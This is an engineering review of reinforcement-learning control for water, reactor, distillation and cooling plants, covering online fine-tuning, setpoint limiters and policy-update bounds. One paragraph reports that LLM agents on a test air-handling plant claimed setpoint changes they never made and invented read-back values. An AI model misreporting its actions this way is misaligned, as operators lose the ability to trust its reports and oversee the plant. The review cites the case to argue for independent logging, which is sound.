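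The run shows that the whole loop can work on a real, disturbed process. The policy changed overnight seven times, and control remained accurate. This matters because a single bad update could have ruined control the next day.

The trial doesn't show how much the updates helped, because no PID controller or frozen policy was run over the same eight days. The largest deviation on any day also depends heavily on that day's disturbances. The deviations reported for the policy exclude the effects of a sensor recalibration on the third day and communication failures on the sixth and seventh.

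Those failures matter for learning as well as scoring. While the connection was down, the policy's commands did not reach the reactor. If the program stored the commanded injection rates as delivered, the nightly update learned from actions that never took place. Gil and colleagues do not describe removing those periods from the data.

Learning on the reactor is also easier and less risky than it would be at a drinking-water plant. The discount factor of 0.9 leaves a reward five minutes away with only 4% of its weight, which suits a fast pH loop but would give very little weight to most of a coagulant dose's effects, because they appear later. A bad nightly update would have wasted some carbon dioxide and perhaps reduced growth, whereas one at a drinking-water plant could affect a town's supply.

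### Coagulant dosing at Drayton Valley

Martha White, a researcher on the Alberta prediction study, co-founded RL Core, which sells learning controllers to water utilities. In its best-known project, which is similar to this report's dosing example, a policy adjusts the coagulant setpoint at the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, within limits that operators manage.

The published results are the company's own. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1 hour. The company calls the second figure a 95% improvement, though it is a 92% reduction. ABmunis, the provincial association of municipalities, is a little more guarded. Its *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* says the pilot indicates that a 13% reduction in chemical use and a 15% reduction in water wasted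 during filter cleaning are possible.

RL Core compared the policy with the operators' dosing in 2025, but it has published no comparison with a frozen policy. More frequent adjustment is an obvious explanation for the faster response, and it doesn't require learning. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, White points out that operators have no time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. A frozen policy that checked the water every five minutes would also respond within the hour, and so might a well-designed fixed rule.

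The Drayton Valley policy's parameters may not have changed during the pilot. ABmunis writes that the system "fine-tunes chemical dosing throughout the day", but that describes adjusting the dose, which any automatic controller does.

RL Core launched a product called RLTune in 2026. According to WaterWorld, RLTune learns from a year or two of a utility's records and then keeps adapting as new sensor data arrive. It can adjust chemical doses, pumps and aeration blowers. Operators can take manual control at any time, and the software does not learn directly from what they do while in control.

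RLTune does not yet have a field result to support its savings figure. Ganesh Rao, the company's chief executive, said a simulation for one new customer predicted savings of 15 or 20% on the customer's power bill. He expected real data within two months and said even 5% would be welcome, which seems sensibly cautious after the Darmstadt result.

### A crude distillation unit and a dividing-wall column

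The largest plant in this group is a 190,000-barrel crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions such as naphtha and diesel. In *Implementation of reinforcement learning for enhanced pressure control*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used logs of several operators' manual adjustments to train a policy to control the unit's pressure. The standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, produced badly wrong value estimates when it learned from the logs alone. The researchers corrected this by adding a penalty of the kind used in conservative Q-learning and by using the total reward that actually followed each recorded action.

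On the real unit, the time operators spent intervening fell by 84%, and the cumulative pressure error fell by 12.8%. The evidence is mixed on whether the controller kept learning in service. Seo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model they trained offline, but their keywords include "offline to online reinforcement learning". Gil and colleagues, describing the same project, write that its developers later improved the policy through online retraining. That could mean continual updates or that engineers occasionally installed a new version, as they did at Yokkaichi.

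The published figures don't separate the effect of later learning from that of the original training. The 84% mostly measures work that operators no longer do by hand. Much of that saving would come from any automatic controller they trusted enough to leave running, and at the ENEOS column, a policy trained on a simulator replaced the same kind of work.

A dividing-wall column is a distillation column with a vertical partition that lets one vessel separate a mixture into three products. Bloor and colleagues describe an industrial example in which the developers trained a policy on plant records and then fine-tuned it online. The policy used a network with a memory of recent measurements. The developers trained it with calibrated Q-learning, a version of conservative Q-learning that keeps the value estimates from falling unrealistically low, so that later learning has a sound starting point.

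Of the two distillation projects, this one more clearly included an online learning stage. But Bloor and colleagues present that stage as a step towards real deployment, so it is unclear whether the policy kept changing once it was controlling production. The column is stronger evidence that engineers want to fine-tune industrial policies than that fine-tuning improved one.

### How much of the gain comes from learning in service

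Only the Almería simulation compares a fine-tuned policy with a frozen copy of itself, and there fine-tuning reduced error by about 5% and control effort by about 6%. The larger figures from the field, such as 84% less intervention or a response eleven hours faster, compare an automatic controller with people who had other work to do. Learning in service probably contributed little to these field results. It is more likely to matter for accuracy, especially when the plant has moved well away from the controller's training data, as both the reactor simulation and the December prediction test suggest.

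A 5% benefit would be valuable over years of operation, but it is hard to measure on a single plant. Engineers would need about 63 days with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain in the dosing plant's daily reward at the usual 5% significance level, even if the days were independent. Over those four months the river could go from ice to spring flood, so the plant would drift while engineers were trying to measure the value of tracking drift.

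Using two matching plants side by side would make the test much shorter, because the same weather affects both. If their daily rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and about nine days would be enough. The Almería site has two reactors with identical characteristics, and Gil and colleagues used one of them. Running a frozen copy of the policy on the other for the same eight days would have provided much of the data needed to measure what fine-tuning adds on a real plant.

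## Limiting how far and how fast the controller may move a setpoint

If engineers can't test every update, they can still limit what any version of the policy can do. They put a limiter between the policy and the plant, and allow learning as long as no single action can do much harm. Because the limiter is a few lines of ordinary code, separate from the policy, engineers can test it once and rely on it for every later version. They can also simulate the worst case by replacing the policy with a program that always moves the setpoint the wrong way as fast as the limiter allows. If operators would have time to stop that program, they should also have time to stop a badly trained policy.

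### The formulas and their order

Let $a_{t-1}$ be the current dose setpoint and $\hat a_t$ the dose the policy requests. The limiter first caps the move at $\delta$, then clips the result to the operating limits:

$$\tilde a_t=a_{t-1}+\min\big(\delta,\max(-\delta,\ \hat a_t-a_{t-1})\big),\qquad a_t=\min\big(a_{\max},\max(a_{\min},\tilde a_t)\big).$$

If the policy makes a decision every $\Delta t$ minutes, a move limit of $\delta$ gives a rate limit of $R=\delta/\Delta t$. For example, a move limit of 0.5 mg/L every 5 minutes is a rate limit of 0.1 mg/L per minute. If engineers later shortened the interval to one minute without changing $\delta$, the dose could change five times as fast.

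*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google controller that applied the limits in this order while exploring the fan speeds and water valve settings of a data centre. The order makes no difference while the current setpoint is inside its range. Suppose, however, that operators lower the upper limit from 45 to 40 mg/L while the dose is at 45. If the limiter applies the range last, the dose drops by 5 mg/L at once, ten times the move limit. If it applies the move limit last, the dose takes ten decisions, or 50 minutes, to get back inside the range. Applying the range last is better when the new limit guards against immediate danger, and applying the move limit last is better when abrupt changes could damage equipment.

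### A storm in half-milligram steps

At 0.5 mg/L per decision, the policy can make six moves before the first one has a visible effect, so it can shift the dose by at most 3 mg/L without feedback. This tightly limits mistakes, but it also slows correct responses. Suppose the dose is 25 mg/L in clear water and a storm raises the required dose to 45 mg/L. The extra 20 mg/L takes 40 decisions, or 200 minutes, and the last increase takes another 30 minutes to have a visible effect. Even if the policy requests 45 mg/L immediately, the dose will average about 10 mg/L too low for more than three hours.

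The limiter should let the coagulant dose rise faster than it falls, because too little coagulant can push turbidity over 0.30 NTU soon after the dead time has passed, while a moderate excess mostly wastes chemicals and slowly fouls the filter. With an upward limit of 2.5 mg/L per decision, the storm response takes 40 minutes, but a faulty policy could add 15 mg/L before anyone saw an effect. Very large doses can also make particles repel one another again and cloud the water, so the plant still needs an upper operating limit.

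Engineers can work out the upward limit from how quickly the plant must respond. Delivering 20 mg/L within an hour takes at least 1.7 mg/L per decision. The downward limit can depend on the constraint margin $m$, which is 0.30 NTU minus the measured turbidity. Let $g$ be the most that turbidity can rise for each mg/L removed from the dose, $m_0$ a margin to keep in reserve, and $P$ the total reduction over the last 30 minutes, which has not yet affected the measurement. The next reduction should then be no larger than

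$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m-m_0}{g}-P\right).$$

With $g=0.02$ and $m_0=0.04$, the limiter allows 4 mg/L of reductions whose effects have yet to appear when the reading is 0.18 NTU, and none when it is 0.26 NTU. Without the $P$ term, the policy could remove 4 mg/L at each of six decisions before the first reduction affected the reading. The formula depends on a good estimate of $g$, and $g$ may be much higher in a storm. It also assumes that the river does not get worse in the meantime.

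*A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to reactors that can produce heat faster than their cooling removes it. Under its method, engineers would choose the overload threshold and the time allowed for cutting the feed based on the available thermal margin, measurement variability and actuator speed. Its illustrative commissioning tests also require some changes to happen by a deadline, such as a 10 kPa cut in the pressure setpoint within 30 seconds. A controller with too tight a rate limit would fail such a test.

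### What the limiter does to learning

Suppose the policy outputs a dose of 45 mg/L but the limiter sends 30.5 mg/L to the plant. If the program stores 45 mg/L with the reward that followed, the replay buffer will contain a false record of what that dose does. The buffer should hold the executed dose, preferably read back from the plant, and the program should log the policy's output separately.

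Reading a setpoint back after each command matters because a controller's own report of its changes can be wrong. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested a different kind of controller, letting large language model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling test plant in South Korea. In at least four of 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. The limiter's log contained the correct history, with each command and the value read back afterwards.

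Accurate records don't solve a second problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. When the limiter allows no more than 30.5 mg/L, requests for 31 and 45 produce the same dose. A critic trained on requests will therefore learn the same value for every request above 30.5, which leaves no slope, or gradient, for training to follow. A critic trained on executed doses avoids this flat region, but the gradient then has to pass through the limiter. Changing the request from 45 to 44 doesn't change the executed dose, so the gradient is again zero. With several setpoints, the policy can still learn in directions that don't push against a limit.

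In practice, the critic is only approximately flat, and its errors can create a gradient where there should be none. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this sometimes helps. But the errors can also push requests further out, where the reward never corrects them. The maximum in the value update $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ should cover only doses that the limiter would allow next. Otherwise, the value of a 30 mg/L dose will reflect a jump to 45 mg/L that the limiter would block.

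The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $w(\hat a_t-a_t)^2$ from the reward, where $w$ sets its weight. This restores a gradient towards the permitted range. In principle, the policy can then request exactly the largest permitted move without a penalty. But an imprecise policy with a heavy penalty will tend to request less, which would slow its response to a storm. In the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the limiter was part of the policy than when the algorithm treated it as part of the plant. With suitable remedies, building the limiter into the policy could work as well or better.

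Engineers can also have the policy choose how far to move a setpoint instead of choosing its absolute value. Durkin and colleagues did this for the initiator feed and coolant temperature in a simulated polymer reactor, and included the current value of each in the policy's inputs. This design gives the policy the information it needs to learn which setpoints it can reach next.

### Wind-up, lag and oscillation

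A limit can also cause integral wind-up in controllers that use accumulated error: while the limit holds the action back, the error persists and its sum keeps growing. Suppose turbidity averages 0.10 NTU above its target during the 200-minute climb in the dose. The accumulated error reaches 4 over those 40 decisions. If turbidity then settles 0.05 NTU below target, the sum takes another 80 decisions, nearly seven hours, to return to zero, and the controller will keep the dose too high for much of that time. A learned policy can have the same problem if it uses accumulated error as an input, as the one at Almería did.

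The standard fix is to stop adding to the running sum of errors while a limit is active. The conventional controllers that generated data for Durkin and colleagues did this. If the limiter is separate from the controller, the fix works only if the limiter signals to the controller that it has changed the action.

Rate limits also add lag. If requests swing by an amount $A$ either side of their average with period $T$, and change much faster than the limit $R$ allows, the executed dose moves in straight lines. It swings by only $RT/4$ and lags the requests by

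$$\frac{T}{2\pi}\arccos\frac{RT}{4A}.$$

If the controller's requests swing by 6 mg/L every two hours, a limit of 0.1 mg/L per minute cuts the swing to 3 mg/L and adds a lag of 20 minutes. With the 30-minute dead time, the total delay is 50 minutes. If the delay reached 60 minutes, which is half a cycle, corrections would push the wrong way, as in Rohrs's example. Larger swings lengthen the lag, so a loop that settles after a small disturbance may keep oscillating after a large one, especially if the controller also responds to accumulated error.

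MPC can reduce this problem. Lazic and colleagues included the range and the move limit in the calculation that planned each sequence of moves, so the plan never included a change the controller couldn't make.

### Small moves and dangerous combinations

A step limit alone gives little protection over a day. With a limit of 0.5 mg/L per decision, a policy can cross the dosing plant's range, from 45 mg/L down to 20, in just over four hours. Some systems therefore also limit the total change. Joo and Kim combined absolute and step limits with hourly and cumulative limits and a waiting time between changes. The limiter refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the step limit.

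The cumulative limit also interfered with the task in one set of runs, where the agents had to warm a chamber by about 0.6 °C. The permitted range of the supply-air setpoint would have allowed a rise of about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed only about 0.5 °C, which was enough to enter the target band but not to reach its centre. This limiter rejected excessive commands instead of reducing them. Rejecting them is reasonable in steady conditions, but in a storm it would leave the dose unchanged when even a partial increase would help.

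*From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes a similar limiter for telecom networks. The software calculates a step with different gains for increases and decreases, then caps it by a maximum step, a remaining change budget and the distances to both bounds. As printed, the formula mistakenly uses both distances whichever way the step goes. A value at its upper bound could therefore never come back down, because its distance to that bound is zero. The cap should use only the distance to the bound in the direction of travel.

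Separate limits also fail when a combination of values is dangerous. In the simulated reactor of Durkin and colleagues, the initiator feed and the coolant temperature each have their own range, but a high temperature with enough initiator present can start a runaway reaction even when both are within range. At a water plant, a dose that is adequate at low flow may be too small at high flow. Engineers can add joint limits, but they need to know which combinations are dangerous, and each new limit might conflict with the others.

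Some designs replace fixed limits with learned or flexible ones. Durkin and colleagues trained a network to predict the control error that an action would cause, and used it to adjust each action before execution. On a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 100, the adjustment raised the score of a policy trained to imitate the recorded runs from 39.5 to 71.3, and that of a stronger policy only from 92.0 to 92.3. The network predicts control error, not constraint violations, so these results are better evidence of improved performance than of safety. The procedure still has an optional step that clips actions to fixed bounds. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) penalises rapid changes instead of forbidding them. A penalty lets the controller move quickly in a storm, but it also allows a large, harmful move if the critic overestimates the benefit by enough.

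### Google and DeepMind's cooling trials

At Google's data centre, Lazic and colleagues based the range for each fan and valve on past operation. Where no records exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and gradually expanding it. The controller made small random moves within its limits for three hours, and the researchers fitted a model to the data. Under comparable conditions, cooling with this model cost about 7% less than with a model trained on a week of ordinary records. Each model ran for only about a day, but the result suggests that small moves within limits can produce more useful data than a much longer record of steady operation.

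*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a separate system that chose cooling actions for several Google data centres every five minutes. Cloud software checked each action against operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again. Google deliberately kept the operating range narrow, giving up some savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Reported savings rose from 12% to around 30% in nine months, which Google credited to additional data. However, the figures are trailing twelve-month averages measured against past performance, with no frozen controller for comparison, so they don't show how much of the rise came from learning.

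Google and DeepMind later worked with the building-controls company Trane on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits in much more detail. A program retrained the value function every day while the controller was in service. Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings, most of them close to the current ones. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions, which software could guarantee, and 24 on measured quantities, for which it relied on predictions.

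Writing the constraints took several attempts. Sometimes they conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to the building's rule-based controller. The engineers also found that some constraints blocked the learned controller from taking useful actions that the rule-based one took, and they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. A practical way to test whether limits are too tight is to check whether they forbid useful actions that the existing controller takes.

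A limit on a chiller's setpoint can be too strict or too loose if the chiller's sensor is inaccurate. In one case, the shared supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, but one chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. Limiting the setpoint to 45 °F would have prevented this energy saving. If the sensor had instead read 2 °F too low, the same limit would have allowed water at 47 °F.

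The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and met the constraints on measured quantities about as often as the rule-based controller. Savings grew during the trials, and Luo and colleagues list better learning, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, while noting that they were field experiments and not a broad rollout. It treats the earlier data-centre system as weaker evidence because that system might have used predictive control, although Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to theirs.

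### Setting and widening limits today

More recent projects still rely heavily on limits that people choose, as RL Core does at Drayton Valley. In Darmstadt, Lademann and colleagues took the few setpoints they permitted from the old rule-based controller. This made operation steadier, but they acknowledge that it also restricted how much the policy could improve on those rules.

Engineers can give a policy more authority by letting it control more equipment, as well as by widening its setpoint ranges. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a plan to move from simulation to a small physical test rig, then to a period in which software only logs the policy's decisions. The policy would next control a non-critical part of the cooling system under supervision, before any broader deployment. Its developers have not yet reported completing these stages.

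Widening a limit can change a plant's behaviour even if the policy's parameters stay the same. If a policy has been requesting moves of 2 mg/L under a limit of 0.5 mg/L, raising the limit to 2 mg/L would quadruple its moves at the next decision. Engineers can check the logged requests for this beforehand. If the policy has often requested moves larger than the limit, they have no plant data on the larger moves it would make, and they should raise the limit in small steps.

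## Limiting how far each update may change the policy

A move limit restrains a policy that has already gone wrong. Engineers can also try to prevent updates from producing such a policy by limiting how much each update changes the policy's behaviour. If the current policy runs the plant well, one that behaves almost identically should run it nearly as well. Theorists have used this idea to prove that small enough updates improve a policy. However, the proof covers only very small updates, and practical methods make larger ones without the guarantee.

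### The improvement bound

Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced conservative policy iteration in 2002. Their algorithm finds a policy that looks better than the current one and mixes the two by using the new policy with a small probability at each decision and the current policy otherwise. If that probability were 1%, the new policy would choose about three of the dosing plant's 288 daily doses. Kakade and Langford proved a lower bound on the mixture's improvement, but every update adds another policy to store. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the proof to any stochastic policy.

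Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of the current policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the candidate. The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the current policy's average choice in state $s$. The predicted gain from the update is

$$G=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the current policy spends in each state. The true gain would use the states that the candidate visits, but nobody knows those until it has run. The bound limits the resulting error:

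$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ G-\frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The policy change $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state:

$$\alpha=\max_s\ \tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big| .$$

If the current policy chooses 30 mg/L with probability 60% and 32 mg/L with probability 40%, and the candidate changes this to 59% and 41%, the distance in that state is 1%.

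The penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$ because the prediction goes wrong only after the policies have disagreed twice. Until the first disagreement, the plant is in states that the current policy would have produced, and the advantage correctly values one different dose followed by a return to the current policy. By the time of a second different dose, the first may have put the water in an unfamiliar state. If the policies disagree with probability $\alpha$ at each decision, they disagree at both of any two given decisions with probability about $\alpha^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards matter for roughly the next 100 decisions, or eight hours. The chance of at least two disagreements in that time is 9% when $\alpha$ is 0.5%, and 96% when it is 5%.

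### How small a certified step is

The current policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so only the probability that an update shifts can add to the predicted gain:

$$\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A(s,a)=\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)A(s,a)\le 2\alpha\epsilon .$$

It follows that $G$ is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. To certify an improvement, this must exceed the penalty:

$$\frac{2\alpha\epsilon}{1-\gamma}>\frac{4\gamma\epsilon\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}
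\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\alpha<\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}=\frac{0.01}{1.98}\approx 0.5\%.$$

The $\epsilon$ cancels, so rescaling the reward doesn't help. Moving the policy in the example entirely to 32 mg/L would take at least 119 certified updates, or about four months at one a night. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sharper version of the bound, with a constant of 2 instead of 4. That raises the limit only to 1%.

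Larger updates may still improve the policy, but this bound doesn't guarantee it. The proof also assumes the advantages are known exactly. At the dosing plant, where a day's readings carry about as much information as seven independent ones, errors in estimating the advantages could easily exceed the gain from such a small step.

### Larger steps without the guarantee

Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical penalty made steps too small to be useful. Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises the predicted gain under a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. TRPO limits the average divergence over visited states, because enforcing the limit in every state is impractical. In their robot experiments the limit was 0.01, which allows an average total variation of up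 to about 7%, or 14 times the certified maximum.

TRPO nevertheless learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A closely related method that used a fixed penalty on changes in behaviour, instead of a fixed limit, never learned to hop or walk forward. This is good evidence that limiting such changes makes learning more stable. But a simulated robot can fall over and start again, so occasional bad updates do far less harm than they would at a water plant.

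*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses the average policy change, which is closer to what TRPO controls. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a similar bound and applied it to constraints. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses the update with the largest predicted gain among those that stay inside the trust region and keep the predicted constraint cost within the budget $\kappa$. They proved that the actual cost after an update is at most

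$$\kappa+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the KL limit and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the candidate's average advantage measured in constraint cost. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Yet no update of any size can raise the discounted cost by more than $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\epsilon_C$. The guarantee is therefore 14 times weaker than a limit that holds without any trust region, and $\delta$ would have to be about 200 times smaller before the trust region added anything.

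CPO trained simulated robots while largely respecting their constraints, so it can work much better than its worst case. However, *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) argues that methods of this type never formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training. CPO's budget also limits only the average, so long runs of violations remain possible.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which appeared in 2017, is simpler and now more common. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio $r$ of the new probability to the old one and maximises the average of

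$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2. If a dose did better than expected, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability is 20% higher. The ratio can still leave this range, because the policy uses the same parameters in every state, and an update that improves it in other states can also change the probability of this dose.

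The ratio is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. Qi and colleagues give the example of an action whose probability falls from 99% to 80%. PPO doesn't clip this change, because the ratio is 0.81, but at the dosing plant it would raise the number of unusual doses from about three a day to 58. PPO does clip an increase from 0.01% to 1%, which would add only about three doses a day. Qi and colleagues study language models, where rare actions are much more numerous, and think the ratio may be adequate when there are few possible actions. But PPO wouldn't clip the fall from 99% to 80% in a plant controller either.

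### Small policy changes with large effects

The bound is of no use to engineers when the policy is deterministic, as it is at Almería. If the old policy always doses 30 mg/L and the new one always doses 30.1, their total variation distance is 100%, the same as if the new dose were 45. The penalty is then $39{,}600\,\epsilon$, although the worst possible loss is $100\,\epsilon$. The KL divergence between the two policies is infinite.

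Adding random noise to the dose makes these distances finite, but they then depend on the amount of noise. For normally distributed doses, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the average dose shift by up to 0.14 standard deviations. That is 0.14 mg/L when the standard deviation is 1 mg/L, and 0.014 mg/L when it is 0.1 mg/L. Reducing the noise would therefore shrink the permitted change in average dose, even though the water still responds to coagulant the same way.

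A more dangerous problem is that averaging over states can hide a large change in rare ones. Suppose storms account for 0.1% of decisions, or about nine hours a year, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mg/L. An update that changes only the storm response can have a KL divergence of 10 during storms and still average 0.01. A divergence of 10 is enough to cut the storm dose from 45 to about 40.5 mg/L. At the 0.02 NTU per milligram assumed for the move limit, a storm reading of 0.25 NTU would become 0.34, well over the limit. If the recent data contain no storm, the measured average doesn't reflect the change at all.

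A small change in dose can break the limit when the plant is already close to it. At 0.29 NTU, cutting the dose by 0.5 mg/L is enough. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing the old and new policies on a stored list of storm readings before release, and rejecting an update if it lowers the dose for any of them by more than, say, 0.2 mg/L. This check also works for deterministic policies, but it covers only the conditions on the list.

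### DeepSPI's stricter neighbourhood

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, studied a related failure in which a neural network treats two different states as the same. In their test maze, two corridors look alike to a policy that always moves right. Moving up earns a large reward at the end of one corridor but brings a much larger loss at the end of the other, which the policy reaches one time in five. A policy that discovers the reward without telling the corridors apart will start moving up in both, and its average return will fall from 4.8 to −1.1. A dosing policy could make the same mistake if its network didn't distinguish ordinary cloudy water from the first hour of a storm.

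Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm, DeepSPI, trains a model of the environment together with the policy, which encourages the network to separate states that lead to different outcomes. The theory limits the probability ratio for every action in every state, rather than the average ratio. Delgrange and colleagues proved that such updates steadily improve the policy and converge on the best one when the number of states is finite and the advantages are exact. They also proved that, with a learned model, the real gain is at least the model's predicted gain minus an error term if the ratio stays below $1/\gamma$.

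At $\gamma=0.99$, this limit prevents any action's probability from rising by more than about 1% of its previous value. Together with the matching limit on decreases, it keeps total variation below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, the same 0.5% as before. The error term multiplies the model's average errors by at least 200 and by the average length of an episode. The main proofs assume an environment that eventually resets. They extend to continuous operation if the long-run mix of states is stable, which it isn't when river conditions drift.

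In the maze, where Delgrange and colleagues set the ratio limit according to the theory, DeepSPI learned to distinguish the corridors and earned about 8, while PPO kept moving right and earned 4.8. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI matched or beat PPO overall, though each run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO. But the implemented algorithm relies on PPO-style clipping, so these scores don't test the guarantee. A variant that trained its policy only on the model's imagined experience had a median score below PPO's.

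DeepSPI also collected data from 128 copies of each game at once, with eight decisions from each copy, or 1,024 decisions per round. One dosing plant would need three and a half days to make that many decisions, all during the same stretch of weather.

### Starting from a controller that engineers understand

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, rely more on the starting policy. They solved a linear MPC problem offline, and the solution divides the plant's possible states into seven regions, each with a linear formula for the action. They built a neural network that reproduces those formulas exactly, then added a small trainable network for each region. The added networks initially output zero, so the policy starts out behaving exactly like the linear controller.

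Because each region has its own trainable part, updating one region's formula doesn't change the others. If clear water and storms fell in different regions, a week of clear water couldn't directly change the storm response. The regions share one value function, though, so an error in it could still cause bad updates in several regions.

Braniff and Tian thought TRPO required too much computation for real-time control, so they used small learning rates instead, acknowledging that this gives no firm guarantee. They also removed the random exploration that is normally part of their base algorithm, which is the same one used at Almería. They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor modelled on a real accident. The simulated reactor's temperature had to stay below 480 K.

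| | YANN policy | Ordinary policy, good start | Ordinary policy, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature violations in 50 training episodes | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Average test cost before training | 94.3 | 800.2 | Over 30,000 |
| Average test cost after training | 92.2 | 664.4 | 603.8 |

The YANN policy had almost all of its advantage before any learning. Training cut its cost by only 2%, and two-thirds of that reduction came from one of the ten test episodes. Cost rose slightly in four episodes, by at most 0.77, so the trained policy sometimes performed worse than the linear controller.

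These results support starting with a good conventional controller. They are much weaker evidence for small learning rates, because Braniff and Tian did not train the same starting policy with larger ones. In their second test, on a pendulum, learning cut the average cost from 271 to 26, but nearly all of the reduction came from two episodes that the linear controller had handled badly. Fine-tuning seems most useful where the initial controller's model is poor, which is also where engineers have the least reason to trust a policy just because it stays close to that controller.

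### Learning rates, update counts and fixed anchors

A learning rate is easy to set, but it limits changes in parameters rather than in doses. The same parameter change may barely affect the dose in clear water but alter it substantially in a storm. A lower rate can also just delay the damage, because ten small updates from the same faulty data may move the policy about as far as one large update.

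Limiting the number of updates, as Gil and colleagues did by training for 50 epochs each night, addresses that problem by restricting how closely the policy can fit one day's data, including any faulty readings. But the count restarts each night, so if the dosing policy shifts by 0.14 mg/L a night in the same direction, it will have moved more than 4 mg/L in a month.

A limit on distance from the offline-trained policy doesn't reset with each update. Software can run both policies on the current readings and keep the fine-tuned dose within, for example, 3 mg/L of the offline policy's dose. This limit holds in every state, including storms missing from the recent data, and it works for deterministic policies. Of the limits compared here, it gives the clearest protection against slow drift, provided the offline policy's dose would still be safe if it were off by 3 mg/L in either direction.

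The same limit also blocks useful learning. With the 15% weaker coagulant from the earlier example, water that needed a dose of 30 mg/L now needs 35.3 mg/L. If the offline policy still outputs 30, the fine-tuned policy can't raise the dose above 33. Engineers could allow a higher dose by making a recent policy the new reference, but they would first need evidence that the recent policy is better.

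## Requiring evidence that a new policy is no worse than the incumbent

Engineers can also require data showing that a new policy is no worse than the incumbent before letting the new policy take over. "No worse" can mean several things, some of which protect the plant more than others.

| Promise | What it requires | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Release test | A released policy is better than the incumbent with high probability | At most a 5% chance of releasing a policy that averages below 100 a day |
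| Running total | Total expected reward never falls below a set share of the incumbent's | At least 2,850 after 30 days, against the incumbent's 3,000 |
| Daily floor | Every single episode, here a day, meets the standard | An expected reward of at least 95 every day |

A release test doesn't limit how much the plant can lose while engineers gather data about the candidate policy. A requirement on the running total of reward does, but it lets good days offset later bad ones. Only a minimum reward for each day prevents that. All three are based on reward, so they protect the turbidity limit only to the extent that the reward accounts for violations.

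No method can guarantee that a learning policy will never do worse than the incumbent. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that even the best possible policy would violate such a guarantee through bad luck. If a candidate averages a reward of 102 a day and the incumbent 100, and their daily rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the candidate still earns less on 44% of days. Comparing averages removes the luck, but engineers still don't know the average reward of a dose the plant has never used. Unless existing records settle the question, they can find out only by risking a loss. Every workable guarantee therefore includes a tolerance, a small probability of failure, or both.

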